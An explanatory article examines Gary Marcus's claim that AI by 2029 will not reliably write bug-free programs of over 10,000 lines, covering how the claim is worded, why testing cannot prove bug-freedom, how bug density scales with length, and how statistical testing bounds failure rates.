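# Can AI write bug-free software of more than 10,000 lines, and how would its reliability be measured?

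## The 10,000-line claim and what its words mean

A bug is a mistake in a computer program that makes it do something other than what it should. Large programs tend to have many. Software engineers have spent decades working out how to find bugs, estimate how many they have missed, and prove, in a few cases, that none remain. The same problems arise for programs that AI systems write. Language models, which learn from very large collections of text and code, can turn an English description into a working program, and people who disagree about how far such systems will go have wanted a way to measure their progress on large software. One measure that people still use comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who predicted in 2022 that AI in 2029 would still not reliably produce bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines.

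### Origin of the claim

At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broad and flexible as human intelligence, by 2029. Marcus replied the next day with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022), and offered to bet $100,000 against Musk's prediction. Because AGI is a vague term, Marcus listed five tasks he predicted AI would not manage in 2029: following the plot of a film, answering questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text, cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a large program, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI managed three of the five. In 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three.

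On programming, Marcus predicted that AI in 2029 would still fail to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines", whether "from natural language specification" or "by interactions with a non-expert user". He added in brackets, "Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count."

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, other people joined, and within days the pool stood at $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Wadhwa and Marcus credited Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, with helping to draw up the list. A week after the letter, Musk had still not answered.

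The list stayed in use after the wager. Matthew Barnett turned the five tasks into questions on Metaculus, a site where users post probabilities for future events, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022). On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, including the programming task in the same words, and sets the deadline two years earlier.

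### Bugs, failures and tests

In ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), the standard vocabulary of the field, "bug" is a synonym for "fault", and one of the definitions is an incorrect step, process or data definition in a program. A failure is an event: the running program visibly departs from its specification. A bug can sit in a program for years without causing a failure, if nobody ever supplies the input that sets it off, and a bug in a busy part of the program can cause thousands of failures a day. ("Defect" is a slippery word, since the vocabulary lets it stand for either the cause or the effect. Here it means the same as "bug".)

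The specification is the statement of what the program should do. It may be a page of English, a list of numbered requirements, an existing program whose behavior the new one has to copy, or a set of logical formulas. A bug is a departure from the specification, so a program with no specification has no bugs. ISO/IEC/IEEE note that specifications can also be wrong.

A test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the output. Test coverage measures how much of the program the tests run. The simplest form, statement coverage, is the percentage of executable statements that run at least once during testing.

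A two-line function is enough to show how a program can pass its tests and still have a bug. This one, in the language Python, writes a single row of a table in CSV, the plain-text format in which commas separate the columns:

```
def write_row(fields):
    return ",".join(fields)
```

Given the fields `Ada` and `London`, the function correctly produces `Ada,London`. A tester might also try a row of three fields, a row with an empty field and a row of digits, and all of these would pass. The first test alone reaches 100 percent statement coverage. Then a user enters the name `Lovelace, Ada`. The function writes `Lovelace, Ada,London`, and the file opens in a spreadsheet with three columns instead of two. The bug was in the code from the start, but it caused no failure until a field contained a comma.

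The usual fix is to put quotation marks around each field, but this introduces another bug unless the programmer also handles fields that contain quotation marks. The original function would have been correct if the specification had ruled out commas, quotation marks and line breaks in fields.

Repairs like this are now routine for a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little or no human help. In *AI Coding Tools*, Perrone describes an agent fixing this same bug. It copies the project into an isolated environment, searches for the export code that mangles rows with commas, writes a test that fails because of the bug, and changes the code to quote the fields. Perrone writes that as recently as 2024, an AI coding tool meant autocomplete, which suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed.

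### The sentence, phrase by phrase

One clean program would show that AI can do the task, but Marcus asked for AI that can do it **"reliably"**. He named no success rate and no range of programs. In the 2024 bet, a footnote sets a pass mark of 20 papers out of 20 for the mathematics task, but the programming task has no pass mark. A strict judge could require a clean result on nearly every attempt, for any program that a customer might reasonably order. Manifold Markets' *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, a prediction-market question adapted from Marcus's sentence, sets a looser standard. The question writer will accept an AI that handles typical projects, such as a website or a library of data structures, even if it cannot write highly secure code or an efficient optimizing compiler.

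The program's length makes "bug-free" a more demanding standard than it looks. In a simplified model where each line independently has the same probability *p* of containing a bug, the chance that 10,000 lines contain none is (1 − *p*)^10,000. At one bug per thousand lines, that is about 1 in 22,000. For an even chance of a bug-free program, the rate would have to fall to about one bug per 14,400 lines, and for a 90% chance, to about one per 95,000. Real bugs are not independent, so these figures are only a guide to how steeply the difficulty rises.

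The question writer at Manifold Markets thought the term **"bug-free"** was "silly" and "untestable", and instead required that the AI's program have no more bugs than a human's. Readers of Astral Codex Ten had made similar complaints in 2022. One pointed out that people can't consistently write 10,000 bug-free lines either, especially without testing. Another suspected that a specification precise enough to define "bug-free" would also run to 10,000 lines. The most lenient suggestion was that the term rules out only catastrophic bugs that leave a program essentially useless.

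A reader answered the first complaint, that the standard is unfairly high, by arguing that a machine with roughly human abilities might well succeed where people fail, as computers do at multiplying ten-digit numbers. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't solve the other problem, that a judge has no obvious way to tell whether a 10,000-line program meets the standard.

Marcus's own framing suggests a human standard. The 2022 letter defines AGI partly by reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". In the 2024 bet, two of the ten tasks call for abilities on a par with human experts, and judging by the order of the list, those two are legal briefs and the 10,000-line program. By that standard, "bug-free" arguably means having as few bugs as expert work, but a judge could also reasonably take it literally.

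A **"natural language specification"** could be anything from a one-sentence request to the five hundred requirements that a reader of Astral Codex Ten imagined, each stating that the program "shall do X and Y". In another Manifold question, *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able to write a sophisticated 2000 line program?*, the specification is a plain-English design document of at most 3,000 words. A short specification leaves most of the program's behavior open, so the program has fewer requirements to violate and can more easily count as bug-free even if it isn't what the customer wanted. A long specification settles more of the behavior, but whoever writes it is doing a good part of the work.

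Marcus offered **"interactions with a non-expert user"** as an alternative to the written specification. Such a user can say what they want, try the result and complain about it, but they cannot read the code, so any bug they don't run into during their trials will remain. The phrase doesn't specify how much the AI may consult the user or whether it may test its own work along the way. The Manifold Markets version allows follow-up questions, tests and several submissions, as if the AI were a consultant hired for a project of about 10,000 lines. That reading seems sensible, since human programmers work that way and running its own code is a basic part of what a coding agent does.

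Marcus returned to the non-expert user in *AI Coding Fantasy meets Pac-Man* (2025), after a reporter at *The Guardian* had asked seven people to build a copy of Pac-Man, the 1980 arcade game, with current AI tools. The results were poor, even though one page is enough to describe the whole game. Marcus argued that the tools could not replace an understanding of debugging, system design or what clients want. Understanding what clients want is more about the specification than the code, and some Astral Codex Ten readers thought it was the hardest part of most software projects.

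**"Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count."** A library is a package of ready-made code that other programs can call. Read strictly, this condition would forbid libraries altogether, and almost no professional programmer works without them. The question writer at Manifold Markets wondered whether Marcus wanted 10,000 lines of assembly language, the notation closest to the machine's own instructions, and instead allowed the program to use libraries no more than human programmers normally do. The best reading is probably one in between, where the program may call libraries but the 10,000 lines must be new code that does real work of its own.

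### What 10,000 lines amounts to

At fifty lines to the page, 10,000 lines of code fill a 200-page book. The kernel (the central part) of the sixth edition of Unix, an operating system from 1975, had slightly fewer lines. Gotree, a more recent program for reading and manipulating evolutionary trees, has 16,000 lines, according to *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), which describes a benchmark built from existing programs.

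Two other programs in the same benchmark show how little one can tell about a program from its line count. Pkl, a configuration language that Apple developed, has 61,000 lines, and a tool that selects and reorders the columns of a CSV file has 87,000. The column tool sounds smaller, but its total presumably includes a lot of shared code that has little to do with columns.

A line of code is a line of the text that programmers write, but counts differ in whether they include blank lines, comments and tests. ISO/IEC/IEEE prefer the term "source statements" and list comments as one type.

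AI makes line count a worse measure, because it can produce lines with very little effort. Coding agents sometimes write a thousand lines where a hundred would do, so an agent could pass the 10,000 mark without doing anything difficult. Padding also makes software look better by defect density, the number of known bugs per thousand lines of code, which engineers often use to express quality. A program with ten known bugs in 10,000 lines has a density of 1.0. Adding 10,000 lines of harmless filler lowers the density to 0.5, though the user meets the same bugs. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of that year's forecasts, dismisses line count as an irrelevant metric when it scores a prediction that AI would soon write 90 percent of all code.

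Short programs can be harder to write than long ones. A few hundred lines that let many processes share the same data safely may take more thought than a 10,000-line website made of similar pages. Marcus guessed in 2025 that AI tools would struggle with the assembly language of the old Atari Pac-Man, where the programmer has few libraries to use and fewer published examples to learn from.

Question writers have responded by changing the claim's other requirements along with its line count. The Manifold question about 2,000 lines compensates for the lower number by requiring features such as a database, several user interfaces and several threads running at once. LordNPython (2023), in *When will a free and public AI be able to write working programs*, raised the number from 10,000 to 50,000 lines but required only "working" programs instead of "bug-free" ones.

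### Three readings of "bug-free"

Most of the disagreement about Marcus's claim comes down to what "bug-free" requires, and there are three answers worth keeping apart.

On the **literal reading**, a bug-free program meets its specification on every possible input and under every condition. One counterexample refutes the claim, however rare the input. If the specification allows commas, the `write_row` function fails this standard even if no user ever types one.

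On the **human-parity reading**, the program has no more bugs than a competent human team would leave if it wrote the same program to the same specification. This is close to the Manifold rule and fits Marcus's talk of human reliability. Applying it requires a human baseline and some agreement about how to weigh many small bugs against one serious one. The Manifold question writer admits that this weighing will come down to personal impression.

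On the **fitness-for-use reading**, the program may have bugs as long as it fails rarely enough for its purpose. The measure is then its failure rate, such as failures per hour of running or per thousand transactions. The acceptable rate depends on the job, since a monthly failure that would only annoy someone playing a game could kill someone with a pacemaker.

A program can meet one of these standards and fail another. Fifty bugs in features that nobody uses may do no harm in practice, yet they could be far more than a good team would have left. A program with only one bug might have fewer than any human team would have left, but if that bug is in the login page, it could make the program useless to everyone who tries to log in.

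## Why passing tests does not show that a program has no bugs

Taken literally, "bug-free" means that a program works correctly on every input, but tests try only some of them. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". There are exceptions, but his reasoning holds for nearly any program of 10,000 lines.

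### Too many inputs to try

Dijkstra's example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at tens of microseconds per multiplication, a complete test would have taken more than 10,000 years. Today, a processor doing a billion multiplications a second would finish in about seven months, and a thousand of them would finish in five hours. But every extra bit of input doubles the number of tests. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers, a standard size on current computers, has 2^128 inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion computers, each running a billion tests a second, would need about 11 trillion years to test them all.

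Most programs take in far more than two numbers. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues note that configuration settings, database contents and the state of connected devices can also change what a program does. Even the two-line `write_row` function has an unlimited number of possible inputs, because a field can hold text of any length.

The exceptions are functions with few possible inputs, because a tester can try them all, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes in its discussion of Dijkstra's remark. A tester can also check every input in part of a larger range. For example, a calendar function has only about 7 million dates to get right within 10,000 years of today, and a laptop can check those quickly. A large program may contain many small functions of this kind, but testing each one completely does not show that they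 work together.

Dijkstra also observed that the multiplier will perform only a tiny fraction of its possible multiplications in its working life, yet we want all of them to be right because we don't know in advance which ones will come up. If we knew roughly how often each kind of input arrives, we could settle for a weaker guarantee, such as a low failure rate.

His solution was to reason from the program's instructions. For example, one instruction halves *b*, and the next subtracts *b* from *r* if *b* is no larger than *r*. Suppose *r* starts out at least zero and less than *b*. After the halving, *r* is less than 2*b*. If *b* is no larger than *r*, the subtraction brings *r* below *b* without making it negative. Otherwise, *r* is already less than *b*. In both cases *r* ends up at least zero and less than *b*, so this argument covers every such pair of starting numbers.

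### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no program can do this kind of reasoning for all code. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs do when they run, as long as some programs have it and others lack it. It states that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. Meeting a given specification is normally such a property.

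No checker can determine, for every program, whether it correctly squares the number it receives. If one could, it could also determine whether any program A stops on a given input. A programmer could write a second program that takes a number, runs A on that input, ignores A's output, and then returns the square of the number. The second program squares correctly if A stops, but never reaches the squaring if A runs forever. Checking the second program would therefore show whether A stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

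The theorem applies only to a procedure that must give a correct answer for every program. It does not rule out a tool that sometimes answers "don't know", or a compiler that rejects any program in which text and numbers might get mixed up, including a few that would have run correctly. Programmers can also write only code that is easy to analyze, or supply a machine-checkable proof with the code, as they have for some substantial programs.

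Rice's theorem is an obstacle to automatically checking whether any program an AI might submit is bug-free. An AI can still write a bug-free program, because it can choose one whose correctness is provable.

### Deciding whether an output is right

Running a program on a million inputs is easy, but someone or something then has to decide whether the outputs are correct. Testers call whatever does this a test oracle. Barr and colleagues observe that researchers had spent nearly four decades improving the automatic generation of inputs without solving the problem of how to check the outputs. They define an ideal "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases.

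Testers can find some bugs without knowing the correct output for every input. A crash usually means something is wrong, and testers can compare a program's outputs with those of an earlier version. Sometimes they can check a known relationship between inputs and outputs. For `write_row`, a tester could write a row, read it back with a standard CSV reader and compare the result with the original fields. This would expose the comma bug as soon as a field contained a comma, without anyone working out the expected output by hand. It would miss any mistake shared by `write_row` and the reader. Where none of these methods is available, a person has to check the outputs.

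Language models now write both code and the tests for it, including the expected outputs. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such tests find bugs. The study collected 73,785 buggy solutions to short programming tasks, written by five of the smaller or cheaper language models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Almost any test exposed the bugs in nearly 60% of these, so the researchers excluded these solutions and kept 6,066 of those with the hardest bugs to detect. They then built test suites from a pool of largely model-written tests, adding tests until each suite covered as many of the program's statements as the whole pool did.

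These suites triggered 32.9% of the hard bugs, meaning that on at least one test the faulty program's output differed from that of a correct one. But they detected only 1–2%, because in nearly all the other triggered cases the test's expected output was wrong too. More demanding ways of choosing the tests made little difference. Hiding the code from the model and having it work out the expected outputs from the task description helped by around 6.6% on average. Since the researchers had picked the bugs for being hard to trigger, the 1–2% doesn't indicate how many bugs of all kinds such tests would catch. The gap between triggering and detecting is more useful, because it means that extra inputs alone would have achieved little.

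A model that misreads a task while coding tends to carry the same misreading into its tests, so the faulty code passes them. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found that when a model wrote tests after producing faulty code, the tests caught about 14% of the bugs, compared with 25% when it wrote the tests first. Asking the model to reason step by step had no apparent effect.

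Buggy code may still mislead more capable models when they write tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that the models best at writing correct tests from correct code were also misled most by buggy code. The correlation is 0.90 for the number of tests and 0.72 for proportions. The 0.72 figure is safer to use because a model that writes more tests will tend to have more of both correct and misled tests.

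### When the specification is silent

An oracle needs something to check the output against, and requests in ordinary English often don't specify the correct output. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function could keep one 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop both and return 1, 3, 4. Which result is correct depends on what the user wants, so only the user can decide.

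A tool can help clarify what the user wants by asking. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and shows the user possible outputs to accept or reject. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the tool raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. TiCoder detects ambiguities through differences between the candidates, so it may miss a wrong assumption that they all share.

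Writing a specification carefully doesn't necessarily close its gaps either. In 1969 Peter Naur published a short text-formatting program with a proof that it was correct. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart later found seven errors in it, blamed them partly on the specification, and wrote a much more careful one. In 1985 Bertrand Meyer found more problems in the new version, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a blog post about Meyer's article. The new specification required the output to match the input up to the point of an error, but left unclear whether that point was the last acceptable letter or the last acceptable word. Meyer also thought it contradictory to describe the input as a stream of characters in one place and a sequence of words in another. A reader of the blog post disagreed, arguing that the input is a stream of characters that can be viewed as a sequence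 of words.

Formal logic removes the ambiguity, but a formal specification can still leave things out. Lahiri cites a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had rated it "strong". A program that always returns an empty list is useless, but it satisfies this specification, and a machine could check a valid proof that it does.

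*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that automatically translating an ambiguous English sentence into logic can produce a check that flags correct code or one that lets buggy code pass.

"Bug" has no fixed meaning for behavior that the specification does not cover. For example, `write_row` produces an empty line both for a row with no fields and for a row with one blank field, so nobody reading the file can tell the two apart. If the specification does not mention such rows, one judge could call this a bug and another could call it a reasonable choice. A 10,000-line program leaves room for many more disagreements of this kind. Judges can reduce them by agreeing beforehand to count only departures from the written specification, but then they have to accept some behavior that any user would complain about.

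### The arithmetic of scale

Even with a complete specification and a perfect oracle, length would still be a problem. Dijkstra pointed out that if each component of a program is correct with probability *p*, a program of *N* components is correct with probability roughly *p*^*N*. When *N* is large, *p* has to be extremely close to 1 for the program to have much chance of being correct. The real probability may be lower, since components that are each correct can fit together badly.

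The same reasoning, applied to lines, gives the earlier figure of a 1 in 22,000 chance that a 10,000-line program has no bugs when the average is one per thousand lines. If the average is *d* bugs per thousand lines, a program of that length has 10*d* bugs on average. If the bugs are independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and the chance of having none is e^(−10*d*).

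| Bugs per thousand lines (*d*) | Average number in 10,000 lines | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 |
| 1 | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Reducing the average number of bugs per program from 10 to 5 helps users, but the chance that a program has no bugs is still less than 1%. Most of the increase in that chance comes after the average falls below one bug per program.

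Because Marcus's wording includes "reliably", the required bug density is even lower. If a judge applied the 2024 bet's pass mark for mathematics and required 20 bug-free programs out of 20, an AI would need a *d* of about 0.0035, or one bug in roughly 290,000 lines, to have an even chance of passing.

### Bugs come in clusters

The formula assumes that a bug in one place makes a bug elsewhere neither more nor less likely. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (Hopkins and Hatton, 2019) provides a good test of this assumption. It studies a library of Fortran numerical routines with some 30 years of heavy use and a carefully kept record of bugs. The paper's table of bug counts lists 645 known bugs across 2,181 routines, 80.2% of which had none. If the bugs had fallen on the routines independently and with equal probability, about 74% would have had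 none, and the expected number of routines with four or more bugs would have been less than one. There were 21 such routines.

About 20% of the routines had at least one bug. Of those, 25% had a second. Of the routines with two, 41% had a third, and of those with three, 47% had a fourth. Longer routines have more room for bugs, but the number of executable lines accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

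Clustering raises the chance that a program has no bugs, because bugs that pile up in one place leave other places free. The size of the effect depends on where they pile up. In the Fortran library, the share of bug-free routines was the same as if bugs were independent and about three quarters as dense as they actually were. If the same reduction applied to a 10,000-line program with *d* at 1, the chance of no bugs would be e^(−7.5), or about 1 in 1,800. That is about twelve times the 1 in 22,000 chance for independent bugs, but still very small.

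Bugs concentrated in particular *programs* make a much bigger difference. Suppose an AI averages 0.01 bugs per thousand lines in half of its programs, perhaps the familiar kinds of program, and 1.99 in the other half. Its overall average is still 1 bug per thousand lines, but about 45% of its 10,000-line programs would be bug-free. An average density can therefore badly understate how often an AI writes a bug-free program. This AI would still not be reliable, since more than half of its programs would have bugs, and a judge who requested only unfamiliar kinds of program would almost never get a bug-free one.

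Data from open-source software suggest that few large programs are free of bugs, even though bugs cluster in some modules. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025) examined 16 Java and Python projects. On average, only 16–17% of modules had any identified bug, but most versions of the programs contained several bugs at once, typically between 3 and 10. Developers fixed many bugs within a day or a week of their introduction, but others stayed in the code for months or years. These counts are too low because they include only bugs that somebody eventually found.

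A well-known pessimistic argument about language models assumes that errors are independent across tokens, the fragments of text that the models write one at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, 100 tokens will all be right only about 37% of the time, and a long program will almost never be entirely right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replies that tokens differ too much for this calculation. It estimates that only 5–10% are key decisions that depend on distant context, and that the rest get easier as the text accumulates. It instead calculates the chance of success as (1 − *e*_key)^*k* × (1 − *e*_non)^(*n* − *k*), where *n* is the number of tokens, *k* is the number of key tokens, and *e*_key and *e*_non are the error rates for key and other tokens. If *k* grows more slowly than the length of the text, the chance of success falls much more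 slowly than the pessimistic argument implies.

This correction also raises the estimate, though nobody had measured all the terms of the formula together when Arbuzov and colleagues proposed it. It may suit essays better than code, because a slightly wrong synonym leaves an essay readable, while a `<` in place of a `<=` can be a bug.

### Mistakes written and mistakes delivered

A coding agent can make many mistakes while writing code and fix most of them before delivery, so the defect rate *d* in e^(−10*d*) should count only the mistakes left in the delivered code.

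Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's first draft has 20 bugs per thousand lines and that each round of checking removes 70% of those that remain. After five rounds, about 0.05 bugs per thousand lines are left, and the chance that a 10,000-line program has no bugs is around 60%. Now suppose that the agent cannot recognize one in twenty of the original bugs, because it misread the specification in the same way in its code and its tests. Then one bug per thousand lines survives however many rounds the agent runs, and the chance of a bug-free program cannot exceed about 1 in 22,000. Repair therefore raises the chance of a bug-free program, possibly by a lot, but mistakes shared by the code and its tests limit how high it can go, and repairs that introduce new bugs lower it.

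*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how reliable checking can make a long task under good conditions. A system called MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. It had copies of a language model vote repeatedly on each move. In a simplified case, if each vote is wrong one time in a thousand, independently of the others, and the first answer to reach three votes wins, a wrong answer wins only about once in 100 million moves.

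Programming lacks some of these conditions. Each move in the puzzle has one right answer, so identical votes are easy to count, but two correct programs can have entirely different code. Voting also fails when the copies all make the same mistake. Even in the puzzle, a few moves took notably more rounds of voting than the rest, which the researchers treated as a sign of correlated errors.

It is less clear whether better models are also better at repairing their own mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which resist self-correction, while weaker models make shallow ones that are easy to fix. This hypothesis is about models that correct themselves without outside feedback. Coding agents get feedback from compilers, crashes and tests written by other people, which can expose mistakes the agent would not have noticed by rereading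 its own code. This feedback does not reveal a wrong output that looks plausible and that no test covers.

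## Estimating a failure rate from testing and use

Testing can put an upper limit on how often a large program fails, though it cannot show that the program has no bugs. Anyone judging whether a program is "bug-free" in the sense of fit for use needs that limit. Engineers refer to how often a program fails as its reliability, and usually express it as a probability of failure per run or a number of failures per hour.

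### The operational profile

A program can be given a probability of failing even if, like most programs, it does the same thing every time it receives the same input in the same conditions. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli explain that software doesn't wear out, and in that sense is simply correct or incorrect. The randomness comes from the inputs it receives from the outside world. If each input has a probability *p* of making the program fail, the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

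The value of *p* depends on who is using the program. John Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, based his approach to reliability on the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in real use. For example, the `write_row` function mishandles commas. It will never fail for a warehouse that exports only part numbers. For a shop where one customer in 500 types a comma, it fails on 0.2% of rows. For a library that stores its authors as `Lovelace, Ada`, it is useless.

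The right unit for reliability also depends on how the system is used. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini suggest using failures per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and the probability of failure on demand for one that acts only in emergencies, such as a reactor's shutdown system.

### The rule of three

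Suppose a tester draws *n* inputs at random from the operational profile and the program handles all of them correctly. If its true failure probability is *p*, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A program with a failure rate above 3/*n* would fail at least once in more than 95% of sets of *n* independent tests.

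If a program passes 770 tests, a figure from a benchmark in which AI rebuilds whole programs, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/770, or about 0.4%. A program that runs a thousand times a day could still fail about four times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million runs would take 3 million runs without a failure.

Even the 0.4% holds only if the tests are independent random draws from real use, and test suites almost never are. Programmers choose tests to cover features and awkward cases, so a suite may contain ten tests of an option nobody uses and only one of an operation everybody uses all day. Many tests are also near-copies of each other. If 770 tests amount to only 50 different checks, the bound is closer to 6%. And if an agent saw the tests and revised its code until they all passed, the lack of failures mainly reflects when the agent stopped, so it is weak evidence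 of how rarely the software would fail in real use.

One experiment shows how the rule of three works on AI-written code when the tests are random. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write 69 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, a much smaller program than Marcus had in mind. They kept the 48 versions that passed all of 200 random tests and ran each on a million more random inputs. For 200 clean runs, the rule gives a bound of 1.5%. The 48 programs averaged 387 failures in the million, or about 0.04%, well below the bound. But a program with that failure rate has a 93% chance of passing 200 tests, so passing them does little to distinguish it from a perfect one.

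Those inputs came from a uniform distribution, in which radar points were equally likely to appear anywhere in a square. *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (Shape of Code, 2026) describes how the software researcher Derek Jones reran four of the programs with a different distribution. When the points clustered toward the center, three of the programs failed up to 3.9 times as often, and the fourth failed less often. Changing only the random seed moved the number of failures by 10–20%. For the three programs that failed more often, an estimate from the original million runs would have been much too low for the clustered inputs, even though the code was the same.

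Profiles can also change over time. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) responds to a mailing-list exchange in which Peter Ladkin mentions 32-bit Unix systems, whose clocks overflow in 2038. Statistical tests run before that date give no evidence of how such a system will behave after it, unless the testers included later dates.

Fuzzing runs a program on very many automatically generated inputs to provoke failures. These inputs don't imitate real use, but fuzzing two programs in the same way still allows a fair comparison. Shafique (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, used agents to rewrite ten well-known Linux utilities and fuzzed both the new and the human-written versions. The AI-written programs were typically as reliable as the latest human-written ones, and often more so. They had fewer memory errors but more hangs, such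 as infinite loops. Shafique adds that this took careful practice and human supervision. The result is encouraging about robustness, but fuzzing usually detects crashes and hangs, not incorrect output.

### The billion-hour problem

The best-known reliability target is for civil aircraft, where a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. The target officially excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers hold the rest of the system to numerical targets. The target is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure from a single critical system, and each aircraft is likely to have many such systems.

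By the rule of three, supporting that rate through testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing.

Littlewood and Strigini get a similar answer from Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. A program therefore needs 1,000 hours without failure to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 more, and a billion to have an even chance of lasting another billion. This is less than 3 billion only because 95% confidence requires more testing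 than even odds.

Regulators have adjusted to this in different ways. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting that rate takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

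Most 10,000-line programs don't need to be nearly as reliable as aircraft software. If one failure in 10,000 hours is acceptable for a business application, 30,000 hours of running without a failure are enough, and a company could collect them in 30 hours on 1,000 machines. The hard part would be supplying realistic inputs and checking the outputs.

### Ways to need less testing

One reply to the billion-hour problem is that assessors also consider evidence besides testing, such as the developers' track record and other engineers' reviews of the design. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence as a prior belief, but Littlewood and Strigini show that the prior would have to supply most of the confidence. If an assessor wants to conclude that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, the assessor essentially has to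 believe that before testing begins.

Conservative Bayesian methods ask for a more modest belief and assume the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor will say only that there is an even chance that the program has no bug capable of causing a failure in use. If it does have such bugs, their combined failure rate could be anything. The program then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing. A high failure rate would probably have shown up already, and a very low one would hardly matter over the next *t*₀ hours, so the worst case lies in between, at about 0.88 failures per *t*₀ hours. A program with that rate would survive the first period with probability 0.41 and both periods with probability 0.17. The chance of getting through the second period, given a clean first one, is then at least

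(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.17) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41) ≈ 0.83.

An assessor with no prior opinion would have estimated 0.5. The improvement depends on the assessor's initial figure of 50%, which needs its own evidence, perhaps a proof covering the riskiest part of the program.

Running many copies at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total hours of testing needed. Butler and Finelli calculated that 10,000 copies would cut their 1.1 million years of testing to 114. They thought more than ten copies would rarely be affordable, because they had expensive fault-tolerant flight computers in mind. For ordinary software in a data center, a million copies could together run for 3 billion hours in about four months. Each copy would need different and realistic inputs, since repeating a test normally adds no information, and something would have to check every answer. Butler and Finelli warned that checking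 often takes longer than running the program.

Software with many users also accumulates hours of use quickly. Ten million people who each use an application for an hour a day produce 3 billion hours in 300 days. But the failures affect those people, and the record applies only to the version they used. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until 15 January 1990, when a fault in newly released software caused a large outage.

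Another approach is to have several versions of a program vote on each output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions written by different programmers, and found many more joint failures than it predicts. In their missile experiment, Ron and colleagues repeated the test with coding agents. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

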